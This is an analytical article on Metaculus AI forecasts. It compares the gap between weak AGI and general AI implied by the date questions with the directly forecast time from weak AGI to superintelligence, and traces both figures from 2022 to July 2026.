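# The time from weak AGI to superintelligence on Metaculus, implied by date forecasts and asked directly

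## Which Metaculus forecasts are being compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. A superintelligent AI would equal or beat the best humans at everything they do. Nobody knows how much time will separate the two. A gap of a few months would leave people little chance to adjust, while a gap of several decades would be more like an ordinary technological transition.

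Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gives two estimates of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. One question asks users directly how many months will pass between a "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Two others ask when a weakly general AI and a "general" AI that meets a stricter definition will arrive, and the gap between those dates is the second estimate. The second estimate has usually been longer. Whether the two really disagree depends on what the site collects from its users and on which questions each number comes from.

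### How Metaculus makes a forecast

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. Anyone can sign up and forecast. Each question has written criteria for what counts as an answer, so that people can agree afterwards on whether an event happened and when. Once the answer is known, the site "resolves" the question and scores everyone who forecast on it. For example, it resolved a question about when the World Health Organization would next declare an international health emergency as 23 July 2022.

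Metaculus added questions about dates and quantities at the end of 2016. On a yes-or-no question, a user gives a single probability. On a date or quantity question, according to Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016), a user spreads a fixed amount of probability over a range of possible values, concentrating it when confident and spreading it widely when unsure. Users do this by moving sliders that shape a bell-like curve. They can also combine up to five such curves with different weights, for example if they think an event will come either very soon or much later.

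Metaculus displays three values from the forecast curve, the median and the two quartiles. In the second half of 2026, it gave the time from weak AGI to superintelligence as 28.1 months (8.45 to 117). The median is 28.1 months, so the forecast puts even odds on the gap being shorter or longer than that. The figures in brackets are the quartiles. The forecast gives a one in four chance that the gap is shorter than 8.45 months, and the same chance that it is longer than 117 months, or nearly ten years. It is skewed toward longer gaps, with the upper quartile more than four times as far from the median as the lower one.

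Those three values belong to the *community prediction*, the single forecast that Metaculus shows for its whole crowd. Metaculus takes each user's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and combines them using weights that rise with rank. The FAQ broadly describes the result as a median weighted by recency, which limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts. Ignoring the weights, if three users give a yes-or-no event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20%, the community prediction is 60%. If the user at 60% withdraws, it moves to 50%. For a date or a number of months, the combined forecast is a full distribution with its own median and quartiles. Metaculus excludes bots by default.

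As a rule of thumb, these weights mean that on a question with N forecasters, roughly the square root of N must forecast or update before the community prediction changes substantially. That is about 19 people on a question with 357 forecasters and about 42 on one with 1,800. A forecast's weight depends on its order by recency, not its age in days, so on a question with few new forecasts, one that is many months old can still be among the newest.

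Metaculus has two ways of dealing with old forecasts. Users who still hold the same view can "reaffirm" it, which enters the old value as a new forecast. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* recommends this because it should make the combined forecast more accurate. The site also withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update, unless the user changes the setting. For most questions, that takes weeks or months. But the question on the gap opened at the end of 2021 and closes in 2150. If its lifetime runs from opening to scheduled closing, a tenth of it is almost thirteen years, so a forecast made on the first day and never updated would stand until 2034.

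### What forecasters stand to gain

Metaculus users stake no money on their forecasts, unlike people who buy and sell shares in outcomes on a prediction market, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Accuracy leaderboards, medals, cash prizes in some tournaments, and the wish to be right motivate them instead.

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a user gave to what actually happened. Its *Scores FAQ* uses a die as an example. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, and a user who forecasts 17% earns an average log score of -0.45 per roll, compared with -0.54 for forecasting 5% and -0.51 for forecasting 30%. A scoring rule is called *proper* if users get their best average score by reporting what they believe, as they do here. For a date or a number, the site takes the logarithm of the height of the user's curve at the true value, after adding a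 thin uniform layer to every curve so that no score can fall to minus infinity. It then reports the result relative to chance (the Baseline score) and relative to the other forecasters (the Peer score).

A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to be honest, but the reward can be tiny. Metaculus averages each score over the whole scheduled life of a question, and if the question resolves early, it counts every remaining day as zero. Otherwise, users could game a question by timing their forecasts. The question on weak AGI opened in January 2020 and does not close until 2200. If it resolved in September 2027, about where the median stood in the second half of 2026, a user who had kept a forecast on it from the first day would be left with about 4% of the average score they had earned while it was open. The incentive to keep refining such a forecast is weak, and anyone who does so is probably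 doing it out of interest.

Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved. Its community prediction scored in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024 in the ACX tournament, a yearly public forecasting contest, and Metaculus reports that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The two date questions and the gap question have not resolved, so this record is at best indirect evidence for the forecasts compared here.

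### The three questions

| | Weak AGI | General AI | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus number | 3479 | 5121 | 9062 |
| What users forecast | a date | a date | a number of months |
| Opened | 18 January 2020 | 23 August 2020 | 30 December 2021 |
| Closes | 1 January 2200 | 24 December 2199 | 1 January 2150 |
| Forecasters, second half of 2026 | about 1,800 | about 1,900 | 357 |

The oldest question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), was posted by a user called Anthony. It asks for the date on which someone devises, tests and publicly announces an AI system that meets four criteria. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) followed seven months later, with the same form but a harder test that includes a robotics task. Below, "weak AGI" and "general AI" mean systems that satisfy these two questions, respectively.

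The third question, called the *gap question* here, is *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, by the user casens (2021). Unlike the first two, it asks for a duration, the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, meaning one that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. Forecasts take effect only once a weak AGI exists, so users can answer without an opinion about when that will happen.

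Its range runs from 0.033 months (about one day) to 600 months (fifty years). Both ends are open, so users can put probability beyond them, and Metaculus lists that probability separately beside the quartiles. In July 2025 Metaculus showed 1.2% on a gap of less than 0.033 months and 12.1% on more than 600. In November 2024 the page for casens' question showed 2.1% and 10.7%. If the true answer lies outside the range, Metaculus scores the forecast like a yes-or-no question, using the total probability the user placed beyond that end.

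In the upper row, the community put about one-eighth of its probability on a gap of more than 50 years, but the forecast doesn't show how much more. To calculate the average gap, you would have to assume how that probability is distributed beyond 50 years, which isn't necessary for the median. In one reading of the general AI question, only 1.7% of the probability fell after the last date, December 2199, but that question covers a far longer range.

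An older Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, which Matthew Barnett asked in May 2020, is about the first "superintelligent oracle", an AI whose job is to answer questions. Forecasters answer it in months, as they do the gap question, and its range ends at 360 months. In October 2025 it had 240 forecasters, and the gap question had 332. The gap question is the closer match for this comparison because it asks about superintelligent AI in general.

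Metaculus does not link a user's answers to these questions. The questions on weak AGI, general AI and the gap are on separate pages, and a user can answer one and skip the others. The gap question has about a fifth as many forecasters as either date question. Metaculus does have formats for related forecasts. A "question group" puts several questions on one page, where inconsistencies are easier to spot, but the community's forecasts within a group still need not be consistent. A "conditional pair" asks how likely one event is if another does or does not happen, but it accepts only yes-or-no questions.

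### The missing date for superintelligence

The most direct check on the gap question would be to compare the date forecast for weak AGI with one for the first superintelligent AI, but Metaculus does not appear to have the second. In June 2026, a search for "AI" on the site showed the date questions for weak AGI and general AI but none for superintelligence. A search for "AGI" in the second half of the year listed the questions on weak AGI, general AI and the gap, and again no date question for superintelligence.

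The search may have missed an obscure or withdrawn question, but people who compare these forecasts would probably have found a well-used one, and they use general AI instead. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one participant was puzzled that Metaculus put general AI eleven years after weak AGI but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. A reply called this an inconsistency that others had pointed out at least twice before. Both used the general AI date for the comparison. *Forecasting AGI*, a February 2025 attempt to gather every Metaculus and prediction market question on the subject, also gave the general AI question as Metaculus's forecast for when AGI arrives.

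The comparison therefore has to use general AI as a substitute for superintelligence. The *implied gap* is the number of months between the median date for weak AGI and the median date for general AI. The *implied date* is the median date for weak AGI plus the median answer to the gap question.

Forum participants found that the interval from weak AGI to general AI, the stand-in for the interval to superintelligence, was more than ten times as long as the direct forecast of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. It seems like the stand-in should be no longer than the direct forecast. An AI that matches the best humans at every task should also be able to pass the general AI test, so general AI should arrive no later than superintelligence.

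## What must an AI do to count under each question?

The written criteria determine whether general AI has to come before superintelligence. The weak AGI and general AI questions each list four tests that a single system must pass. The gap question only defines superintelligence, and its definition is far more demanding than either set of tests.

### Weak AGI

A typical college-educated person could easily complete all four tests for weak AGI. The AI must be able to:

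- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The standard is the silver prize of the Loebner competition, a contest for chatbots. To win it, according to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, the AI has to convince the judges that the human is the AI.
- Score at least 90% on a Winograd-type language test, such as the Winogrande dataset. Each item contains an ambiguity that takes some knowledge of the world to settle. In "the jar would not fit in the cupboard because it was too wide", the word "it" means the jar, but if "wide" becomes "narrow" it means the cupboard.
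- Match the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The exam has to date from roughly 2015 to 2020.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game rewards the player rarely, so a program that learns by trial and error has little to go on.

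The difficulty of the Turing test depends on the judges. Metaculus' administrators inferred that the criterion means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past Loebner contests had asked the chatbots Winograd-type questions.

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an older version of the question, which required the AI's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers could freely use other mathematics problems that were arguably distinct from SAT exams. The limit was still in place when *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* quoted the question, when the median date for weak AGI was April 2026. Metaculus has since dropped the limit, which makes the test much easier to satisfy because a model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams.

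All four abilities must belong to a "single unified software system". The AI should be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe the game as it plays. This is meant to rule out a bundle of separate programs, each built for one test. On *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, one trader bet against weak AGI because of this requirement and the one about Montezuma's Revenge.

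A confident, credible statement from the developers that their system can pass the tests is enough for the question to resolve, even without a public test. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day a talk, paper, press release or other public report first describes the system and its capabilities. If a company describes a system in March and the experts accept it in September, the question resolves as March.

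### General AI

For general AI, it is enough that at least some humans could complete each test. The February 2026 text of the Metaculus question requires an AI to:

- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files. The test is "adversarial", meaning that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and to try to unmask the computer.
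- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, of the kind on sale around 2021, or something equivalent. The AI gets suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, and has to do the rest on its own.
- Average at least 90% on a set of questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled, now better known as MMLU, which tests expertise across a wide range of academic subjects.
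- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Only the AI's first answer to each problem counts ("top-1"), and the program has to pass every test case ("strict accuracy").

An AI can meet the Turing test and model car requirements with one successful demonstration, either of the task as described or of something sufficiently similar. Metaculus' administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

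An older version of the Metaculus text also required at least 75% on every subject in the Hendrycks set, so an AI that scored lower on even one subject would have failed, whatever its average. *Forecasting AGI* still listed this condition in February 2025, so Metaculus must have removed it in the following year.

The requirement for a unified system carries over almost word for word, with the model car in place of the video game. The AI should be able to report its progress and identify objects as it assembles the car. The three-person vote, which only settles disputes in the weak AGI question, can resolve this one by itself, as can a demonstration or a statement from the developers, whichever comes first. The date is again that of the first public description.

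The list for weak AGI includes an Atari game, the SAT and a Winograd test, none of which are on the list for general AI. A system could in principle meet the general AI criteria while failing to learn Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours, and general AI would then arrive before weak AGI. Forecasters evidently think this is unlikely, since their median date for weak AGI is years earlier.

### Superintelligent AI

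To count as superintelligent, an AI must equal the best humans of 2021 at much more than office work. The gap question's examples include playing e-sports and physical sports at the level of top professionals, preparing and serving food, providing psychotherapy, making original art, and designing software and AI systems. The AI must also be able to make scientific discoveries that could have won a Nobel Prize in 2021.

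The AI also qualifies if it can design other AIs, or "sub-agents", that do the tasks. No single sub-agent has to do them all. For example, the AI could design one robot that beats professional footballers and another that is an outstanding brain surgeon.

Because nobody can check every human task one by one, and an AI's abilities will probably grow gradually, there is a further rule. An AI counts as superintelligent if, for any given task, it already has the ability or can learn or invent it in less than seven days. During that week, it must have access to the internet, and to computing power and other resources similar to those of other AIs of its time. An AI that has never cooked would qualify on cooking if it could equal the best chefs within a week. A model kept in a sealed test environment can still qualify, because the question concerns what it could do outside.

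The gap question relies on "widespread media and historical consensus" about when the first superintelligent AI appeared, rather than on pass marks or a named committee.

The gap question uses the weak AGI question's definition for the start of the count. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* expressed uncertainty about which definition of weak AGI applied. It also wrongly reported that the gap question and the general AI question share a definition of strong AI. The gap question doesn't mention a model car or a programming benchmark, and the general AI question doesn't require Nobel-level science.

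The gap most naturally starts on the date the weak AGI question resolves, which is the day such a system is first publicly described. But the gap question's title refers to when a weak AGI "is created", and a company could build a system months before describing it. The gap question also can't have a clear answer while people disagree about which system was the first weak AGI.

### General AI as a floor

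A superintelligent AI should be able to pass each of the four general AI tests:

- Holding a two-hour conversation without seeming like a machine is easy for people, although the AI might have to hide how much it knows and how fast it thinks.
- Hobbyists assemble model cars, and the definition of superintelligence also covers cooking and professional sport, which are much harder for a robot.
- No one person is an expert in all the subjects in the Hendrycks set, but a superintelligent AI has to equal the best person in each of them.
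- The best programmers can solve interview-level coding problems, and the definition names professional-level software design explicitly.

If so, general AI arrives before superintelligence or at the same time. Write *W*, *G* and *S* for the dates on which weak AGI, general AI and superintelligence arrive. In any future where *G* is no later than *S*, subtracting *W* from both gives

*G* − *W* ≤ *S* − *W*

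so the time from weak AGI to general AI can't be longer than the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. For example, if weak AGI arrives in January 2028 and general AI in January 2031, superintelligence comes at least 36 months after weak AGI. This works even if general AI arrives before weak AGI, although the floor is then negative and doesn't tell us anything.

The time from weak AGI to general AI is only a minimum for the time to superintelligence, which could be much longer because professional football and Nobel-level science are much harder than assembling a model car and passing two benchmarks. Yet the Metaculus medians for the second half of 2026 put general AI about 38 months after weak AGI and superintelligence only 28.1 months after it, about ten months below the supposed minimum. Subtracting medians isn't quite the same as subtracting dates within one future, which may explain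 the discrepancy, but the time to general AI may also not be a true minimum.

### Could superintelligence come before general AI?

*Forecasting AGI* points out that an AI might be able to do every purely intellectual task before any AI meets the robotics criterion. That AI might well be superintelligent as the word is commonly understood, but it wouldn't satisfy the gap question, which requires cooking and sport. Under the written definitions, superintelligence could come before general AI only in a few special cases.

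One conflict between the questions involves sub-agents. Suppose the first superintelligence is a language model that writes code itself but leaves building the model car to a separate robot controller it has designed. The gap question allows this, but the general AI question excludes a set of sub-systems that each specialize in one test. The conflict is probably minor, because an AI that directs its own robots should be able to identify the parts and report on progress, which is the sort of integration the general AI question describes. People in 2021 could talk about a model car while building it, so if neither the AI nor anything it can design in a week can do that, it isn't superintelligent in the gap question's sense either. People could still disagree over whether the language model and its robot are one system or two, and the committee could settle that by vote.

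The seven-day rule leaves more room for superintelligence to come before general AI, because a superintelligent AI only needs to be able to "learn/invent" an ability within a week. Nobody is likely to manufacture a robot footballer that quickly. If a finished design counts, an AI could be superintelligent before a robot exists that can assemble a model car, but not if the robot has to work. The definition's examples, such as serving food and competing in sports, better fit a requirement for a working robot. Even if a design is enough, the delay before general AI would be short, because the general AI question assumes that the AI has suitable hardware, and an arm for assembling a small kit is much easier to build than a robot footballer. If the AI needs the full seven days to learn the assembly task, that accounts for about a quarter of a month.

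The benchmarks could also contain mistakes. A superintelligent AI has to match the best humans, but even they can't reliably earn marks on a question with a wrong answer key. If more than a tenth of the interview-level problems in APPS had faulty tests, the best programmer might score below 90%, and so might a superintelligence. *Forecasting AGI* says errors in APPS might make its threshold hard to reach. Errors in the Hendrycks set are less of a concern because OpenAI's GPT-4o had already scored 88.7% on it by early 2025.

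Limits on training data can't reverse the order, because the general AI question has none. The old SAT limit applied only to weak AGI. Read literally, it would have disqualified a superintelligent AI that had trained on hundreds of SAT exams, so superintelligence could have arrived before weak AGI. But the limit changes only *W*, which appears on both sides of the inequality. A later date for weak AGI shortens the times to general AI and to superintelligence by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which is longer.

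The most serious exception is secrecy. The general AI question uses the date of a system's first public description, while the gap question depends on when superintelligence was created. If a company built a superintelligent AI and announced it a year later, historians might date superintelligence to its creation, but the general AI question would resolve to the date of the announcement. Testing time doesn't cause the same problem, because once someone judges that a system qualifies, the general AI question resolves to the date of its first public description.

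Secrecy could reverse the order, though, only if every system that could meet the general AI criteria stayed out of public view until after the superintelligence existed, including earlier models from the company that built it and models from its competitors. For secrecy to explain a shortfall of ten months, forecasters would have to expect roughly that much delay in a typical future.

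## Do the two readings agree, and how has the difference moved?

The two readings disagree, but by much less than they used to. In July 2026, the latest month with a record of all three medians, the implied gap was 38 months and the gap question's median was 28.1 months. In late 2025 they were about 69 and 33 months. Most of the narrowing came from the forecast date for general AI, which forecasters have moved by years at a time. The gap question has stayed between about 26 and 42 months in every reading since 2022 that clearly belongs to it.

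### The latest figures

In July 2026, Metaculus showed these medians and quartiles:

- Weak AGI: 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029)
- General AI: 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 to October 2036)
- The gap question: 28.1 months (8.45 to 117)

In a copy of the page stored on 26 July, the median forecast for weak AGI was 13 months away and the lower quartile was two months away, so forecasters saw a one in four chance of weak AGI by late September.

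The date forecasts imply a gap of 38.2 months, from 3 September 2027 to 8 November 2030. That is 10.1 months longer than the answer to the question that asks for the gap directly.

Adding 28.1 months to 3 September 2027 gives an implied date for superintelligence of early January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Taken literally, the crowd expects an AI that can beat the best surgeons, footballers and physicists in January, and one that can assemble a model car in November. This order looks wrong, since superintelligence should include the abilities of general AI.

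The ten-month difference between the two readings is small compared with the uncertainty in these forecasts. A rough interpolation from the quartiles, assuming the upper half of the gap forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, suggests that forecasters gave about a 44% chance to a gap longer than the 38 months implied by the date forecasts.

The quartiles also agree better than the medians. If weak AGI arrives on its median date, the quartiles of the gap question imply superintelligence in mid-May 2028 and early June 2037. The quartiles for general AI are late March 2028 and October 2036. Superintelligence therefore comes after general AI by two months at the lower quartile and about eight at the upper. The order is reversed only at the medians. This is a crude check, because it ignores the uncertainty about when weak AGI will arrive.

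Still, the width of the forecasts doesn't justify the mismatch. Someone who is very unsure about both dates can still be sure that one event comes no later than the other. Forecasts consistent with that order should have medians in the same order, unless the way medians are calculated prevents it.

### The readings since 2022

The table lists the medians for both dates, the implied gap, and the answer to the gap question. The last column is the implied gap minus that answer. A dash means there is no reliable reading from that time. Where Metaculus gave only a month, the calculation uses the middle of that month.

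| Reading | Weak AGI | General AI | Implied gap (months) | Gap question (months) | Difference (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | about 144 | 41 | about 100 |
| Early 2023 | in just over 2 years | in about 10 years | about 95 | – | – |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| About January 2024 | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 | 57 | 25.8 | 32 |
| November 2024 | 2 October 2027 | – | – | 42.2 | – |
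| February 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 42 | – | – |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | – | 29.9 | – |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | – | – | – |
| Late 2025 | 19 November 2027 | August 2033 | 69 | 32.6 | 36 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | – | – | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – | – | – |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 | – | – |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 | 28.1 | 10 |

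Two rows combine values from different weeks. The 2022 row pairs an August answer to the gap question with dates from the end of October. The late 2025 row pairs an answer from 28 October with dates that are probably a few weeks later. Neither mismatch matters much, because the differences between the two readings in those rows are so large.

The implied gap is longer than the directly forecast one in all four rows that give a difference. The gap question may have given the longer time in the winter of 2024 to 2025, but there is no full reading to confirm it.

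### 2022 and 2023

The widest difference is also the earliest. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cited both kinds of forecast, writing that Metaculus predicted AGI in 2029 and superintelligence 41 months later. Scene Wiki's *Superintelligence*, a collection of passages from the blog, includes the sentence. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released an audio version of the post on 5 August 2022.

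Alexander linked to the definitions instead of naming the questions, and the links are lost, but the questions are fairly clear from the numbers. The AGI in the sentence must be weak AGI, because the date given, 2029, is close to the Metaculus median for weak AGI and more than a decade before the one for general AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament on existential risk, lists those medians for 31 October 2022 as 2028 and 2040, and calls general AI "strong" AGI.

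The 41-month figure most likely came from the gap question, which had opened seven months earlier and whose range it fits. The oracle question also existed by then, but its later medians were much lower, at 19.7 months in December 2024 and 19.1 in February 2025.

Adding 41 months to 2029 puts superintelligence between mid-2032 and mid-2033. The median forecast for general AI at the time was about seven or eight years later than that. Alexander's sentence therefore implied superintelligence in about a decade, while the general AI question implied a wait of almost two decades for an AI that could pass four tests.

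Alexander kept using the shorter reading. In a later post about the same tournament, which had no question about superintelligence, Alexander noted that Metaculus expected superintelligence "very shortly after human-level intelligence". That fairly summarizes the gap question if weak AGI counts as human-level, but it is hard to reconcile with the date forecasts at the time, which put several years between weak AGI and a system that meets the harder tests.

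The contrast is even starker in the Effective Altruism Forum comment that compared an 11-year gap with a ten-month wait for superintelligence. The comment put general AI in 2038, which implies weak AGI in about 2027. These medians lie between those of October 2022 and July 2023, so the comment probably dates from the winter of 2022–23.

The ten months are harder to trace. The commenter didn't name a question, and ten months is far below every reading of the gap question in the table. The oracle question is a likelier source because its median has usually been lower. If so, the commenter was comparing general AI, which has to assemble a model car, with an AI that only has to answer questions. Such an oracle could well arrive before a capable robot, so it need not come after general AI. The figures of 132 and 10 months would then be less contradictory than they seemed, and it is better not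 to count the ten months as a reading of the gap question.

By early 2023 the implied gap was shrinking quickly. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, probably from that spring, reported forecasts of weak AGI in a little over two years and general AI in about ten, a gap of just under eight years.

In July 2023 the median forecast for weak AGI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the early 2020 forecast, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. The date comes from a repost, Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023).

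The forecast date for general AI had moved earlier by even more. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites a graph by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in which the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. If the graph starts in 2020, when the general AI question opened, the date moved from around 2070 to around 2030. The early 2020 forecast for weak AGI was about 2051, so the implied gap would have been around two decades. There was no direct forecast to compare it with until the gap question opened at the end of 2021.

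### The LessWrong post

The fullest discussion of the mismatch is *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, probably from around January 2024. It subtracts the median date for weak AGI (14 April 2026) from the median date for general AI (26 January 2031) to get about 57 months. It compares this with the 25.82 months from the gap question, and asks whether the forecasts are inconsistent or the questions differ in some important way.

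Those figures implied a superintelligence date of early June 2028, more than two and a half years before the median date for general AI. The median answer to the gap question was less than half the gap implied by the date forecasts.

The post's mistake about the definition of strong AI makes the puzzle look milder than it is. The gap question asks about superintelligence, a harder milestone than general AI, so 57 months should have been the minimum answer. The actual answer was 32 months below that minimum, so it was too low by at least 32 months. If the two questions had shared a definition, the 32 months would only have been a disagreement between two estimates of the same interval, either of which might be too high or too low.

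Commenters offered several explanations:

- Metaculus may have too few forecasters, with too little motivation, to remove an inconsistency that a commercial market would quickly eliminate.
- Different people may be forecasting on the different questions, with different views about AI, and some may not know that the other questions exist.
- Users may forget to update some of their forecasts.
- The median of a difference need not equal the difference between the medians. This could separate the numbers even if the same people answered all three questions and each of them was perfectly consistent.

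No one in the thread calculated how much any of these would account for. One commenter also wondered whether average forecaster quality falls as the crowd grows.

The post's median date for weak AGI, April 2026, has passed, and so has the January 2026 median from July 2023. The weak AGI question was still open in July 2026, with its median more than a year away. A median date has an even chance of being too early, so two misses prove little, especially as they come from the same crowd within about half a year. But they show that a forecast can stay about two years away as time passes.

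### An apparent match

The two readings seem to agree around the turn of 2025. On 23 November 2024, the Metaculus forecast on the gap question was 42.2 months (12.1 to 142). In February 2025, the date questions implied a gap of 41.7 months, with weak AGI forecast for 14 October 2026 on Anthony's question and general AI for 4 April 2030 on Metaculus.

The match between the November gap and the gap implied by the February dates is probably a coincidence, because the forecasts changed a lot in between. The median date for weak AGI was 2 October 2027 on the November page, and by February it had moved almost a year earlier.

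To compare the two readings fairly for November, we need the general AI date from the same week. The readings would have matched only if that date had been about April 2031, 42.2 months after the weak AGI median. If the date was already at its February value, the implied gap was 30 months, about a year shorter than the gap question's answer, and the forecasts were in the expected order. If it was later than April 2031, the implied gap was longer than the gap question's answer, as usual.

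A fair comparison for February needs the gap question instead. Its forecast was 42.2 months in November and, on Metaculus, 29.9 months on 4 July 2025. The implied gap matched this forecast almost exactly if the forecast had not started to fall by February, and was 12 months longer if it had already fallen to 29.9. The best guess is a difference between those two, which still makes this one of the periods when the readings were closest.

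### Opposite directions in 2025

Over 2025, the gap implied by the date forecasts grew, while the forecast on the question that asks about the gap directly shrank. A fixed feature of the questions might explain a constant difference between the two, but it less easily explains why they moved in opposite directions.

Both dates moved later during the year. The median for weak AGI went from October 2026 to 2 May 2027 in mid-July, was little changed at 19 April 2027 at the end of August, and reached 19 November 2027 late in the year, a delay of 13 months. The date for general AI moved 40 months later, from April 2030 to August 2033, so the implied gap grew from 42 months to 69.

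The implied gap may have been even larger in the summer. At the end of August, the forecast for weak AGI was 19 April 2027. There is no reading for general AI from that month, but if its forecast was already August 2033, the implied gap was 76 months.

The central forecast on the gap question fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 29.9 in July. The lower quartile fell from 12.1 to 8.15 months and the upper from 142 to 120, so the whole forecast had shifted toward a faster transition. By 28 October the central forecast had risen to 32.6 months, still below its November 2024 level. Forecasters now expected a shorter gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, even though they had come to expect general AI later.

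Someone could hold both views by thinking that weak AGI will take longer than expected, but that AI research will be so automated by then that the rest goes quickly. That person should also expect general AI soon after weak AGI, but the general AI forecast moved the other way.

The forecast on the oracle question changed little over the same period, from 19.7 months in November 2024 to 22.4 months in October 2025. The forecast on the gap question was more than twice as high as the oracle forecast in November 2024, but less than one and a half times as high by October 2025. In autumn 2025, the forecasts on both questions that ask directly for a duration were therefore under three years, while the two date questions implied almost six.

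### 2026

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which stores a copy of the Metaculus page from 26 February 2026, shows a median forecast of April 2033 for general AI. Another Longterm Wiki copy, from 15 March, shows September 2032, seven months earlier.

Neither copy includes the date for weak AGI. The nearest readings on either side are 19 November 2027 and 23 June 2028. If the date was between these two, the implied gap was 58 to 65 months in February and 51 to 58 months in March.

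On 20 June the Metaculus medians were 23 June 2028 for weak AGI and February 2033 for general AI, which implies a gap of 56 months. Since late 2025, the weak AGI median had moved seven months later and the general AI median six months earlier, shortening the implied gap by 13 months. There is no June reading for the question that asks for the gap directly. If its value was between October's 32.6 months and July's 28.1, the implied gap was still 23 to 28 months longer.

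By 26 July, about five weeks later, the forecast date for general AI had moved 27 months earlier and the date for weak AGI almost 10 months earlier. The implied gap fell from 56 to 38 months. The change in the general AI date again accounts for the fall, since the earlier date for weak AGI on its own would have widened the gap.

By the square-root rule of thumb, about 44 new forecasts are enough to move a question with 1,900 forecasters substantially. So a few dozen people who update after the same news can shift the median by years, which could explain a change of this size in five weeks.

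Over the whole period from late 2025 to July 2026, the difference between the readings fell from 36 months to 10. The forecast date for general AI moved 33 months earlier and the date for weak AGI less than three, which shortened the implied gap by about 31 months. The answer to the gap question also fell, by 4.5 months, which on its own would have widened the difference. Nearly all of the convergence therefore came from the general AI question.

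### What made the forecasts move?

Few sources explain the movements, and none gives a dated cause for a change in the gap question. In one forum discussion of the Metaculus history, participants noticed that the expected date drifted later during 2021, then moved sharply earlier in 2022 and 2023. One of them suggested that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to reason step by step, might have been pivotal because it began to attract attention in early 2022. The same person thought the data were too noisy to link the turn to a particular month, since some forecasts from early 2022 had later dates than some from late 2021.

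Metaculus also lets users list "key factors" for a question and vote on how strong they are. On the general AI page stored in February 2026, a Chinese war with Taiwan had 83 votes and strong US government regulation of AI companies had 50. Other entries were a collapse in funding for AI companies and published evidence that AI agents can reliably complete chains of more than 50 steps. These factors might change the forecast date in future, so they don't explain why it moved from 2030 to 2033 and back.

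The median date for general AI moved more than three years later in 2025, and changes in the question's wording don't explain the shift. Dropping the minimum of 75% on every subject in the Hendrycks set made the test easier, which should have brought the date forward.

### The wait for general AI as a multiple of the wait for weak AGI

There is a regularity in the date forecasts that helps to explain why the implied gap changes so much. In each reading, general AI was between three and four times as far away as weak AGI, counting from the day of the reading:

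| Reading | Months until weak AGI | Months until general AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | about 68 | about 212 | 3.1 |
| About January 2024 | 27 | 85 | 3.1 |
| February 2025 | 20 | 61 | 3.1 |
| Late 2025 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |
| June 2026 | 24 | 80 | 3.3 |
| July 2026 | 13 | 51 | 3.9 |

The early 2023 figures, a little over two years and about ten years, give a ratio between four and five, but they are too rounded to support a firm conclusion. The ratios for January 2024 and late 2025 depend on approximate dates for the readings.

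Forecasters could produce this pattern by thinking mainly about the speed of progress. If they decide that AI is advancing half as fast as they had believed, a milestone two years away moves to four years away, and one six years away moves to twelve. The gap between the two milestones also doubles, from four years to eight. If forecasters reason this way, the implied gap will always be two or three times the wait for weak AGI, so it will be long when weak AGI seems far off and short when it seems close.

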